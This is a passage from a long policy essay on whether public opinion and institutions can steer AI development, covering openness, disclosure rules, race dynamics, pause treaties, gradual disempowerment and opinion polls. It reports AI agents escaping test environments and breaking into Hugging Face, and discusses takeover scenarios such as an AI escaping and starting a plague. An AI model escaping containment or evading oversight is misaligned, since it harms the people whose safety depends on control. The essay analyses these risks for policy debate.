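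When the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo asked Aaronson whether this duty held even if it would doom the world, Aaronson said no. He said that even a sane deontologist might torture a child if certain that nothing else would save the world, and that experts should likewise act without public approval if nothing else could work. But he doubted that anyone could be that certain in real life. Before acting on such a belief, he would remind himself 500 times that he was "running on corrupted hardware", Yudkowsky's phrase for the way people's minds mislead them. His duty is a very strong presumption rather than an absolute rule, because people who plan to save everyone in secret are often wrong about what they know.

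The same caution led Aaronson to dislike what Orthodox researchers called a "pivotal act", a single drastic step to stop anyone from ever building a misaligned AI. One example was using an obedient AI to run a worldwide surveillance regime. He feared that such an attempt could cause the disaster it was meant to prevent.

In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan, who hosts a podcast about AI risk, Aaronson gave a blunter reason for involving the public. He said that the historical alternative to settling disagreements democratically is violence, and that there has never been a third option in which the most rational people take charge and everyone else goes along. He added that people who feel a secret elite is deciding the future of civilisation will get angry, and the elite won't be able to carry on.

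Aaronson's claim is too strong as history, since courts, central banks and even some monarchies have settled disputes peacefully without asking voters. But those arrangements lasted because enough people accepted them, and it is hard to see why people would accept a private group's decision to transform or endanger their lives if they couldn't peacefully reverse it. The claim also doesn't depend on the public being wise, since voting can be worthwhile simply because the losers can accept the result and try again.

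None of this made him confident that institutions would work. In the comments on his post, he put the chance of human extinction in the next century at one in six or higher, and thought AI would probably play a part if it happened. The disaster he most feared was a "slow-moving trainwreck", which he likened to climate change because the obstacle would be aligning everyone's incentives. In his view, safety advocates need public support and should seek it, but a society could have plenty of it and still fail.

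### Secrecy and openness

Voters can't act on dangers that companies hide from them, so governing AI by the public's values requires openness. Aaronson told Filan that the AI safety community's emphasis on secrecy was one reason he stayed away from it for years. Some of its members believed that a small group should work out the answers without publishing them, because publishing would speed up AI. He thought this was dangerous even given their goals. In his account, science has succeeded for 300 years because researchers share their results and try to replicate each other's, while secrecy lets bad ideas survive uncorrected.

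Aaronson also defended releasing products. Other companies had language models before 2023, but ChatGPT astonished people because anyone could open a free account and try it. Aaronson argued that if such tools were going to exist anyway, people should see them early enough to prepare for what came next. Yudkowsky disagreed. By Aaronson's account, he thought Elon Musk had doomed the world by helping to start OpenAI, which moved first and forced Google and others to speed up. Other critics said OpenAI was too closed because it would not publish its training data or explain how to reproduce its models.

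Filan raised the most serious difficulty. Openness helps people make informed demands of their government, but if everybody could make a nuclear weapon, no government could control nuclear weapons democratically. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, describes a biological example in his newsletter, *Import AI 431*. Researchers used freely available AI tools to design more than 76,000 variants of 72 dangerous proteins, without making any of them. The software that DNA sellers use to check orders for dangerous sequences did not reliably catch the variants. It improved after the researchers shared their discovery with the right people and helped to patch it, but no version caught everything.

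Aaronson accepted that AI research might one day have to become secret, as American nuclear research did around 1939, but he wanted to delay this as long as possible. He would stop publishing when he saw a clear path from the work to someone actually being in danger. A general worry about speeding up AI was not enough, he thought, because a rival would publish whatever OpenAI held back. He had already taken a firmer position on his blog. When a reader urged OpenAI to release its code and models to everyone, he replied that anyone could then run the models with all the safeguards removed.

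His position makes sense because "openness" can mean releasing very different things. Voters need to know what AI systems can do, what harm they have caused and how well the safeguards work. They rarely need the model itself or instructions for building one, which are what an attacker would want. Some information would be useful to both, such as a detailed report on how a model helped to design a pathogen. Independent inspectors could examine those details in private and publish their conclusions.

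Secrecy can be dangerous even when the motive is good. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns that governments afraid of misuse might keep AI in the hands of a trusted minority, who could then use it to lock in their power, perhaps permanently. Outsiders also find it hard to tell caution from self-interest. *AI Narrative Breakdown. A Critical Assessment of Power and Promise* (2026) quotes an OpenAI statement that it would make sense to become less open as AI got closer, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science". Gillespie's interview with Clark for Reason magazine, *Anthropic Co-Founder* (2026), covered whether Anthropic should have held back its powerful Mythos model from general release. The public can hardly judge such a decision without information that the company controls.

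### Clark's appeal to the public

Clark has argued for public control of AI from inside the industry. He was Anthropic's head of policy when he gave a speech in Berkeley, California, in October 2025, and now leads the Anthropic Institute, which Anthropic created to share publicly what it learns about the challenges of powerful AI. In the speech, he said he was optimistic about how far the technology would go but also "deeply afraid" of it, because companies were growing powerful systems they did not fully understand.

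Clark thought people in AI should spend less time trying to convince the public of particular dangers and more time listening. He described a relative of his wife's, a schoolteacher, who dreamed of being stuck in traffic behind a robot car, honking and screaming but unable to do anything. He wanted companies and officials to hear more from labour groups, social groups and religious leaders, and said the rest of the world would want, and deserved, "a vote over this".

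He then argued that people worried about jobs should force AI companies to share economic data, and that people worried about children, mental health or misaligned systems should force them to monitor for harm on their platforms and publish what they find. He expected a crisis that would let politicians do far more than they otherwise could, and he wanted these disclosure rules in place before it came. This order is sensible, because legislators who start collecting evidence during a crisis will probably write their rules before they have it.

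David Sacks, then the White House's lead adviser on AI, responded to the speech by accusing Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when a regulator or legislature comes to serve the industry it should oversee. A large company might welcome strict rules, for example, because its smaller rivals can't afford to follow them. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were sincere. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's staff were worried but called the company's mission hypocritical because its work makes building AI seem acceptable for anybody.

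Sincere people can still ask for rules that suit them, so the proposal's content matters more than the motive. A duty to publish evidence of harm would give Anthropic's critics something to use against it, which makes regulatory capture a less likely explanation. Capture would be a better explanation if Clark had asked for licences that only a few companies could obtain. But a company that chooses what to measure can disclose a great deal and still leave out what matters most.

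### Opponents of public steering

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, AI policy writer Leicht argues that safety advocates should not try to build a popular movement. Nobody yet knows which policies will work best, he says, so the right demands keep changing. A movement that had formed around pausing AI at the level of GPT-4, a 2023 model, would be making an unworkable demand today. Experts can change their minds quickly, but members of a mass movement often see a change of goal as betrayal.

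Progress on AI safety is also hard to see. Road safety campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could check whether fewer people were dying. Nobody can measure the risk of extinction in the same way. Leicht expects a movement that can't measure its progress to drift towards more popular causes, such as hostility to big companies, and to embarrass the experts whom politicians now take seriously. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) gives some support to the worry about drift. It finds little strong evidence that prominent warnings about AI have increased public interest in regulating it, and argues that talking to people directly about extinction may not be a workable way to mobilise them.

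Leicht's argument is more about tactics than principle. He values the public's existing support for AI regulation, and fears that politicians will dismiss it as artificial if they find that wealthy funders organised it. He would prefer groups that speak for a particular constituency, such as young people or artists. Aaronson could accept most of this, since persuading the public doesn't require marches. The point about measurement is harder to answer. Clark's disclosure rules would provide figures on some harms, but an annual count of incidents wouldn't show whether the chance of a catastrophe had fallen.

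Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, objects to the demand that more people take part directly in more decisions about AI, from design to use. He thinks the grounds for this demand are weak, and he would leave the task of governing AI to existing political institutions. A reader can agree with him and still want elected governments to follow public values. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply to sceptics more generally by identifying eight common arguments against democratising AI that they consider misconceptions. They concede that democratising AI may have real drawbacks and that people still disagree about what the phrase means.

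Another objection is that the public may not have the shared values the argument assumes. Masley, in *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, criticises the view of democracy in which a good majority secretly agrees about how to live, and reformers need only discover its values and push minorities into going along. Majorities can also be wrong. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* points out that an AI trained in the 1960s would have absorbed moral defects that many people at the time saw nothing wrong with.

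Both points are strong objections to building one set of majority values into AI permanently, but weaker objections to governing AI through elections, because voters can change their minds and rights can protect those who lose. Siddarth and colleagues had already ruled out letting majorities override human rights, and wanted technology to serve many different human goals. Governing AI by public values is much less attractive without that limit on majorities.

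### When the argument works

The public can learn from AI's harms only if those harms are visible and grow gradually. Aaronson compared AI to an old shower that can go from freezing to scalding, where you turn the handle until you feel some warmth and then slow down. He expected AI systems to deceive people clumsily before they could do it well, and told Filan that once AI had harmed people, much stronger restrictions would become justified and politically possible. He agreed with Yudkowsky that humanity was probably doomed if a system could go from harmless to unstoppable in one step.

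Some of the early warnings Aaronson expected have arrived. In NPR's *Anthropic co-founder says slowing AI is a 'collective action problem'* (2026), Clark said that deception and escapes by AI agents had been academic until that year, and that people had now seen them "in the wild". His example was the hack of the software platform Hugging Face. More than 1,000 OpenAI agents broke out of the environments meant to isolate them, and some then divided up roles and shared information. But warnings do not guarantee a timely response. In *Import AI 458* (2026), Clark recalled that societies acted too late on COVID even though they could see it spreading.

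People also need honest information, and the companies hold most of it. Clark admitted to NPR that no third party could validate what the companies were saying. Without that validation, a voter has no good way to decide between Clark, who says the danger is real, and Sacks, who says the warnings are a sales tactic.

Even with honest information, few people can assess the evidence themselves, so they need experts they have good reason to trust. Kokotajlo compared AI to vaccines, which most people accept without understanding the science. But doctors largely agree about vaccines, while AI researchers disagree in public about how dangerous AI is, and many of the best-informed researchers work for AI companies. Independent experts with access to the systems would help the public more than more warnings from the industry would.

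Elections must also be able to change what companies do. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) calls the hope that they can the "democracy fallacy", arguing that economic power and digital technology now reinforce each other too strongly for democratic institutions to check them. Clark offered a counterexample to this sweeping claim on the BBC's Newsnight. According to Інше ТВ's *Нам потрібно пригальмувати зі ШІ, каже співзасновник Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian report of the interview, he said that society regulated the oil barons of the last century so that people no longer had to worry about the character of the men who ran the companies. He wanted the same for AI, along with a brake pedal for the industry, but did not explain how to build one.

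Finally, there must be few enough developers for a government to regulate. Aaronson was working on watermarking, which hides a statistical signal in text to show that an AI wrote it. He reasoned that if only three companies had the best models, someone would need to convince only those three to use it. He called this a temporary solution, because even if everyone else stayed three or four years behind, by 2027 people could run models like those of 2023 on their own computers without any safeguards. He also admitted that having so few companies was bad for democratic input. Siddarth and colleagues would go further, since they want the public to break up the concentration that makes AI easier to regulate.

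## The case that institutions will fail

People who expect institutions to fail with AI often think well of humanity in other respects. In *Are you just pessimistic?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares say they are keener than the average person on nuclear power, genetic engineering and nanotechnology, and probably less worried about nuclear war. They expect a wonderful future if people avoid wiping themselves out. They make an exception for superintelligence because other technologies don't think for themselves, plot to escape or build even more powerful technology, so a good record with aircraft or vaccines would do little to reassure them.

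### A failure that nobody survives

Engineers usually make dangerous machines safe by studying what went wrong. In January 1967 a fire in the Apollo 1 capsule killed three astronauts during a launch rehearsal. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the fire to a probable cause, a worn wire near a leaking coolant line in a cabin full of pure oxygen. Six of the seven later missions that tried to land on the Moon succeeded.

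In *Will there be warning shots?*, another part of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI companies cannot learn this way. Developers train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until it performs well, and nobody can tell from the numbers why it misbehaves. When chatbots flattered vulnerable users and fed their delusions, companies retrained the models to do it less, without finding the cause. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the developers to alchemists who watched colleagues go mad and didn't know that mercury was poisoning them.

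They also doubt that people will learn much about the fatal failure from survivable ones. An AI a tenth of the way to superintelligence makes clumsy mistakes that people can stop, but a misaligned superintelligence would give no warning before it was too late. They therefore think engineers will get only one try.

Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar argument about the public in a comment on Aaronson's 2022 post. He wrote that people would be "FURIOUS" if they understood what was happening in the AI industry, but that they would realise too late, because the public can affect AI companies only slowly and to a limited degree. He thought the public should have more say, but he expected the outcome to depend on how roughly 1,000 engineers trained and used their systems.

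The best reply is *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of the book. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI called Sable that escapes and starts a plague. Its makers do no real safety testing, hundreds of companies adopt it uncritically, and intelligence agencies blame its cyberattacks on human hackers. Kraus finds this implausible. Like Barnett, he thinks visible harms such as job losses, scams or bioterrorism could alarm the public into demanding rules well before superintelligence exists.

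Like Barnett and his co-founders, Kraus also doubts that a clean break separates AI systems weak enough to study from the first one able to kill everyone. Without that break, each generation of AI could help researchers make the next one safe. This weakens the argument but doesn't refute it. Smooth progress makes it more likely that older safety methods will keep working, but there will still be a first system that could defeat humanity if it tried, and nobody can test beforehand what it will do with that opportunity.

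In August 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares predicted that it would not be news when AI systems tried a little harder to escape, but in the summer of 2026 it was. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test and broken into Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had felt the breach "viscerally", and the company paused model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A week after the disclosure, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for preparations to slow AI down if necessary.

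*Warning shots for AI existential risk* proposes that an effective warning must be timely, visceral, sudden and unexpected. The break-in was clearly sudden, and visceral at least for Altman. But it also showed how little a company may know about its own models. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Hugging Face had contained the intrusion and told the police days before OpenAI connected it to its own tests. If a company can miss an escape this conspicuous, it will probably miss one that is harder to detect.

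### Why nobody wants to wait alone

Even if leaders understand the danger in time, competition may stop them from acting on it. In James Miller's argument about the United States and China, both rush ahead although both would prefer that neither did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The table below illustrates this with invented numbers. Two developers, A and B, each choose whether to wait for better safety methods or rush ahead, and higher numbers are better for that developer.

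| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 8 |
| A rushes | A gets 8, B gets 0 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B waits, A gets 6 by waiting and 8 by rushing. If B rushes, A gets nothing by waiting and 2 by rushing. So A does better by rushing, whatever B does. B faces the same choice, so both rush and get 2 each instead of the 6 each they would get if both waited.

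This can happen even when both know that rushing might end in catastrophe. Suppose A gets 8 if it wins the race safely, and counts both losing and catastrophe as 0. While B waits, A will rush at any risk of catastrophe below 25 per cent, because a 75 per cent chance of 8 is worth 6, the same as waiting. If A instead counts catastrophe as minus 100, a 2 per cent risk is enough to make it wait. A government that fears defeat as much as ruin is very hard to slow down. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, publicly compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks.

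People inside the companies describe their position in much the same way. The signatories of the July statement "Pacing the Frontier" included Amodei of Anthropic and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. According to the text quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

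Penalties can change the result. Suppose a government takes 3 points from any developer that rushes:

| | B waits | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| A waits | A gets 6, B gets 6 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| A rushes | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets −1, B gets −1 |

Waiting is now better for each developer, whatever the other does, so both wait. Any penalty above 2 would be enough if inspectors caught every cheat. If they caught only half, the penalty would have to exceed 4, since a developer who cheated would expect to face it only half the time.

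A national government can impose such a penalty on its own companies but not on a rival country. One proposal, Mutually Assured AI Malfunction, would have states deter each other by threatening to sabotage any rival's bid for superintelligence. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that the scheme relies on various assumptions. Two are that states can see how far their rivals have got and that they can sabotage a project without starting a war.

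Verification can help even without a penalty. In the first table, if B waits as long as A waits but joins the race as soon as it catches A rushing, A collects winnings at the rate of 8 only until B notices, and at the rate of 2 afterwards. In a race lasting a year, A would have to hide its rush for more than eight months to beat the 6 it could have had by waiting. Good inspectors would make that unlikely. But if A expects B to rush regardless, A will still rush, so the two sides need some trust to begin with. And if AI starts to speed up its own development, a lead of a few weeks might be decisive.

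The most detailed attempt to solve these problems is *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo's team at the AI Futures Project published in 2026 as a recommendation and not a prediction. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as essentially an arms control deal that lets each country take its time without worrying that the other will cut corners and race ahead.

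Kokotajlo explained how it would work in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. About 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare to each other. Verification equipment might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new data centre. Developers would publish how they train their models, which would make cheating much harder and unsafe methods easier to spot.

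Countries would keep building data centres during a long pause, so they could race much faster than before if the deal collapsed. Plan A would therefore let each side destroy the other's new computing capacity, either with remote kill switches or by putting the data centres in third countries, where a rival could destroy them without bloodshed. America might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at only 5 to 20 per cent. Even if it did happen, Kokotajlo thinks there would be roughly a 15 per cent chance of total catastrophe.

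Other supporters of a pause also acknowledge its drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) accepts that its proposed treaty would give up America's lead, risk leaking secrets to inspectors and impose costs on industry and financial markets. Axios estimated that about 40 per cent of the stock market depends on AI, which gives many voters a personal reason to dislike a slowdown.

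AI companies might try to agree among themselves, but Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the risk of antitrust scrutiny may deter them from working together on safety even when this would clearly be beneficial. Sponsors of state AI legislation nevertheless asked the companies to negotiate a joint framework for pacing development, which third parties could verify (New York State Assembly, 2026). The legislators said that this would not replace government action, but that AI was moving too fast to ask only governments to act.

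Competition is a strong reason to expect failure if everyone must act alone, but a weaker one once rivals ask for common rules. OpenAI did so when it proposed an international body able to slow development, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. However, a company gives up very little by asking for rules, since it can keep racing until they exist.

### Rules that miss the danger

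Governments can also respond quickly and forcefully to the wrong thing. Yudkowsky and Soares give COVID as an example. Biosecurity experts had long warned that poor lab safety might start a pandemic. When one came, scientists could not rule out a lab leak, which seemed reason enough to ban the riskiest experiments on viruses. Yet in August 2025 such research was still largely unrestricted around the world, and the issue had become more partisan.

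After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to and now had an excuse. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a similar response after a terrorist uses AI to make a biological weapon. AI companies might say the disaster proves they must hurry to build a better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had tricked the model into helping, the companies might say it needed to be more intelligent to detect the trick.

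The American response in 2026 gives some support to this worry. Nolan describes how the Trump administration restricted the release of powerful models, which forced Anthropic to suspend two of them for several weeks and OpenAI to delay another. These restrictions limit who can use a finished product, so they can do little to prevent an accident inside an AI company. For example, one of the two models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

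Voluntary rules can also miss the danger because a company's promise to stop is much weaker if the company itself judges when the promise applies. OpenAI's safety policy has a "critical" level of risk, at which the company has promised to pause development until it has better controls. Several outside experts told Fortune that the break-in may have crossed that threshold, but OpenAI has not confirmed whether it did.

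Even a response that addresses the danger may create another. Governments often take emergency powers in a crisis and keep them afterwards. President George W. Bush declared a national emergency three days after the September 2001 attacks, and presidents of both parties kept renewing it for more than two decades. Their incentives favored renewal, because a president who ends an emergency will get the blame for the next attack, while one who renews it faces almost no political backlash.

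An AI emergency would be even harder to end than a war or an epidemic, because people would still know how to build a dangerous AI. Officials who had gained the power to license developers, inspect computers or monitor researchers could always say the threat remained. If AI made surveillance cheaper, they could also watch their opponents more easily.

People can reduce both problems by preparing in advance. The Iraq example suggests that governments in a crisis use existing plans, so safety advocates can try to have a better one ready. Yudkowsky and Soares draw this lesson themselves, and Clark's disclosure rules would serve the same purpose. Legislators can give emergency powers an expiry date and restrict what they cover. Inspectors can check a few hundred large data centres without spying on everybody. Plan A would open the data centres used for AI research to inspection but keep those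 serving customers private, and each country would regulate its own companies.

That reassurance would fail if people could eventually build dangerous AI with ordinary equipment, which is part of Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to nonproliferation.

### Citizens whom the state no longer needs

People could also lose control of their governments without an AI rebellion or a military coup. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people partly because people steer them, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because both need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. This dependence on people is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

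The process starts with work. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US economic output, and for more than a century about 60 per cent of output has gone to pay for labour. Companies make what people want largely because people have wages to spend. An AI that could do nearly all mental work would break this connection. A company could copy it for the cost of computing power and run it day and night, without the taxes and regulations that come with employing people. Competition would also push firms to drop close human supervision, as Barnett and his co-founders expect. People who saw this coming would have less reason to train for a career, which would make them easier to replace.

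As wages shrink, governments would also rely more on taxing AI profits. Political scientists use the term "rentier state" for a country that lives on income such as oil revenue instead of taxing its citizens' work. Its rulers can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and they have less need to please anyone else. Other states had to educate their people and extend political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and willing soldiers. *Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 set of essays, is named after the "resource curse" that leaves many people poor in countries rich in oil or minerals. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Kokotajlo worried that governments would come to see citizens without jobs as "just mouths to feed".

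Soldiers and police currently limit what a government can do to its people. The government cannot treat soldiers, police or their families too badly, because they might overthrow it or stand aside while others did. They can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Automated weapons would remove both limits, and AI surveillance could let a government prevent a protest.

Automation also makes a coup easier. Someone who seizes power illegally today needs the cooperation of thousands of soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse. With enough automation, the plotter would only need control of the AI. Kokotajlo fears that a few companies could choose their systems' values in secret, and that robot armies commanded by superintelligent AI might eventually hold the real power.

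Elections could continue, but votes would have less and less effect on what the state did. Politicians would ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing ones meant. Kulveit and colleagues expect the law to become too complicated for people to follow without AI help. Public services might even improve for a while, which would make citizens' loss of influence harder to notice. At worst, people would be unable to afford land and energy because AI systems could put both to more profitable use.

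Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would solve the economic problem, but would make citizens depend on the state just as the state is ceasing to depend on them. Giving voters more power over the state has a similar weakness if AI increasingly shapes what they believe. *Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process. It suggests starting by measuring it, for example by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make.

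Two cases give good reason to doubt that the process would go this far. Retired people don't work, and no army needs them, but politicians court them because they vote. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. Strong institutions can therefore survive when governments lose some of the dependence on citizens that helped to create them. Neither case is a full test, though, because in both the government still relied on human officials, police officers and soldiers.

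*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their power. This objection is useful because that loss of power could itself interrupt progress. Mass unemployment would leave companies with fewer customers and might reduce the money available for new data centres. It would also give millions of voters a reason to demand restrictions while their votes still counted. But an interruption would help only if people used it to protect their power, and competition between states would push governments to resume AI development.

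Plan A offers a partial answer. It describes a future in which only 8 per cent of Americans have jobs by 2036 or 2037 and everyone else lives comfortably on a dividend from the AI economy. To keep power from concentrating, several companies in several countries would have comparable systems, and developers would have to publish the values they trained into them. That would make it harder to build an AI with a secret loyalty to its owner. It would not restore the bargaining power that people get from being needed, so much would depend on securing citizens' rights before they lost that power.

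### An optimist's doubts

The physicist Michael Nielsen wants to be hopeful. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) calls how well institutions supply safety one of the glories of civilisation. Most people are far safer than their ancestors were, even though technology has given individuals more power to do harm. But he came to doubt whether he should work on science and technology at all, and considered withdrawing his own book about neural networks.

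Nielsen's doubts begin with the limits of markets. When the Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, kept crashing, sales collapsed and rival manufacturers learned to build safer planes. The market responded because the danger was immediate and customers could see it. Markets do much worse when harm is slow or hard to measure, or when it falls on other people. Nielsen calls protection against such harm non-market safety, and thinks AI needs a lot of it. Companies will make chatbots polite and reliable because customers want that, but they have little commercial reason to prevent harms that don't affect sales.

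He worries most about what he calls recipes for ruin, instructions simple and cheap enough to follow that a small group could use them to cause a catastrophe. He expects superintelligence to speed up their discovery. An AI that does exactly what its user wants is no protection if the user belongs to a doomsday cult. Technical work on alignment may even make matters worse, since safer products sell better and so hasten the development of more powerful ones.

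Nielsen looks at two ways for institutions to supply the missing safety. One is to tax dangerous AI according to the harm it might do, but governments struggle to price even familiar harms. The Obama administration put the damage from a tonne of carbon emissions at roughly $50, the first Trump administration at less than $10 and the Biden administration at over $200. The danger from an AI system is even harder to price, because its worst uses may be unknown when it goes on sale.

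The other is surveillance, to catch people before they can use a recipe for ruin. For example, DNA sellers in the main industry group screen orders and keep the records for at least eight years. Nielsen discusses proposals to encrypt such records, so that investigators could open them only with something like a search warrant, for instance after a new disease appeared. This would protect customers' privacy and still help identify an attacker. But the people who run protective systems can themselves be dangerous. The FBI concluded that the man who posted anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001, killing five people, was a US army biodefence researcher.

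Nielsen believes that long-term safety will probably require more surveillance, but fears that under existing forms of governance this surveillance could do as much harm as the dangers it is meant to prevent. He writes that "we desperately need institutions which do a better job supplying safety". He is sceptical that AI companies will supply it themselves, since market pressure favours those that put growth first. When he wrote, he was not confident that any leading company would make a real sacrifice for safety that the market does not reward, and he advised people not to work for one that wouldn't.

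Nielsen stops short of predicting that institutions will fail, because pessimists often mistake not knowing a solution for there not being one. As a teenager he expected a nuclear war, and his teachers warned him about acid rain and the ozone hole. People dealt with several of these dangers in ways that few had foreseen. He decided to work on new methods for institutions to favour protective technologies over dangerous ones, though he had no proof that these methods would arrive in time.

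## Whether the public is informed and decent enough to steer by

Nielsen wants institutions that supply more safety, and voters in a democracy can insist on them if they see the need and care enough. The case for governing AI by public values assumes that most people are informed and decent enough to do both. Opinion polls are better evidence of how informed people are than of how decent they are, because it is easy to sound decent to a pollster.

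### What people say about AI

In a poll that the Associated Press and the research centre NORC released in October 2026, 64 per cent of American adults said AI was moving too fast, while 27 per cent thought the pace about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Only about half said so of promoting innovation, and slightly fewer of competing with China. In a Fox News (2026) poll of 1,002 registered voters in May, 80 per cent also put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation.

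People also worry about extinction, though more of them worry about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73 per cent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Asked which worried them more, 52 per cent chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent chose AI agents acting on their own.

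Because a single poll can mislead, Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five for the research site Our World in Data. He left out polls of volunteers who sign themselves up, citing one in which 20 per cent of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When the Pew Research Center put the question to people it had recruited at random, 3 per cent agreed. All five of Roser's surveys used random recruitment, and in each, more people viewed AI negatively than positively.

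Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), which covers 3,488 adults surveyed in June, reports the widest gap between concern and excitement about the growing use of AI in daily life. Fifty-two per cent were more concerned than excited, up from 37 per cent in 2021, and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned.

Some results are less gloomy. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Americans want to feel in control of AI* reports that 42 per cent of voters expected AI to be more helpful and 39 per cent more harmful. People also view AI more favourably in their own lives. In an October 2026 poll of 2,545 adults for ABC News and the Washington Post, described in The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, 57 per cent called AI bad for society but 50 per cent called it good for them personally.

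People outside the United States also have a stake in AI. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 25 countries in 2025, the share of adults who were mainly concerned about AI was as low as 16 per cent, in South Korea, but no country had more than three in ten adults who were mainly excited. Around half of adults in the United States, Japan, Germany and France had heard a lot about AI, compared with 14 per cent in India and 12 per cent in Kenya. Steering by the values of everyone AI affects will therefore require consulting many people who have barely heard of it.

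### How far the wording matters

Quinnipiac's 73 per cent needs careful interpretation, because somebody who puts the chance of extinction at one in a hundred could honestly be "somewhat concerned" about what AI could "potentially" do. The ABC poll had a more demanding question, and 33 per cent saw a "high risk" of human extinction. Politico's September poll of 2,064 adults offered a scale. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reports that 17 per cent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. A campaigner could therefore cite a poll to support a claim that 17, 33, 63 or 73 per cent of Americans fear extinction from AI.

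The complaint about speed is more robust. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey in which 63 per cent said "too quickly", almost the same as in the AP-NORC poll, even though people could answer "not sure" and 16 per cent did. Those who chose "not sure" seem to be people who would otherwise have said that the pace was fine or too slow.

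Competition with China makes public opinion on AI harder to interpret. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a September survey of 2,051 adults in which very few wanted to stop AI altogether, and most thought the United States must develop it faster than China. In Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026), most voters preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. A person can consistently want the United States to win and want safety more, but only respondents to the second survey had to choose between the two.

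In *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven reran an existing poll with 500 adults, interviewed them about their answers, and found that they weren't all judging the same "AI". This may help explain why Americans split almost evenly in 2025 when Ipsos asked about "products and services using artificial intelligence", but leaned heavily towards concern when Pew asked about AI in daily life.

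Experiments give a better measure of how easily people change their minds. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. Some read a hopeful, gloomy or balanced statement about AI and automation from an invented politician, and others read nothing. Of those who read nothing, 64 per cent wanted politicians to intervene. The hopeful statement lowered that share by 2.6 percentage points and the gloomy one raised it by 6.7. The statements moved some people, but a clear majority still wanted intervention even after reading the hopeful one. *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025), which reports a separate American experiment with 2,142 people, found that good news about AI's effect on the environment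 also reduced support for regulation.

Battiston and his colleagues then offered people real petitions. Almost 43 per cent said they would sign one, and about 3 per cent did.

### What people know

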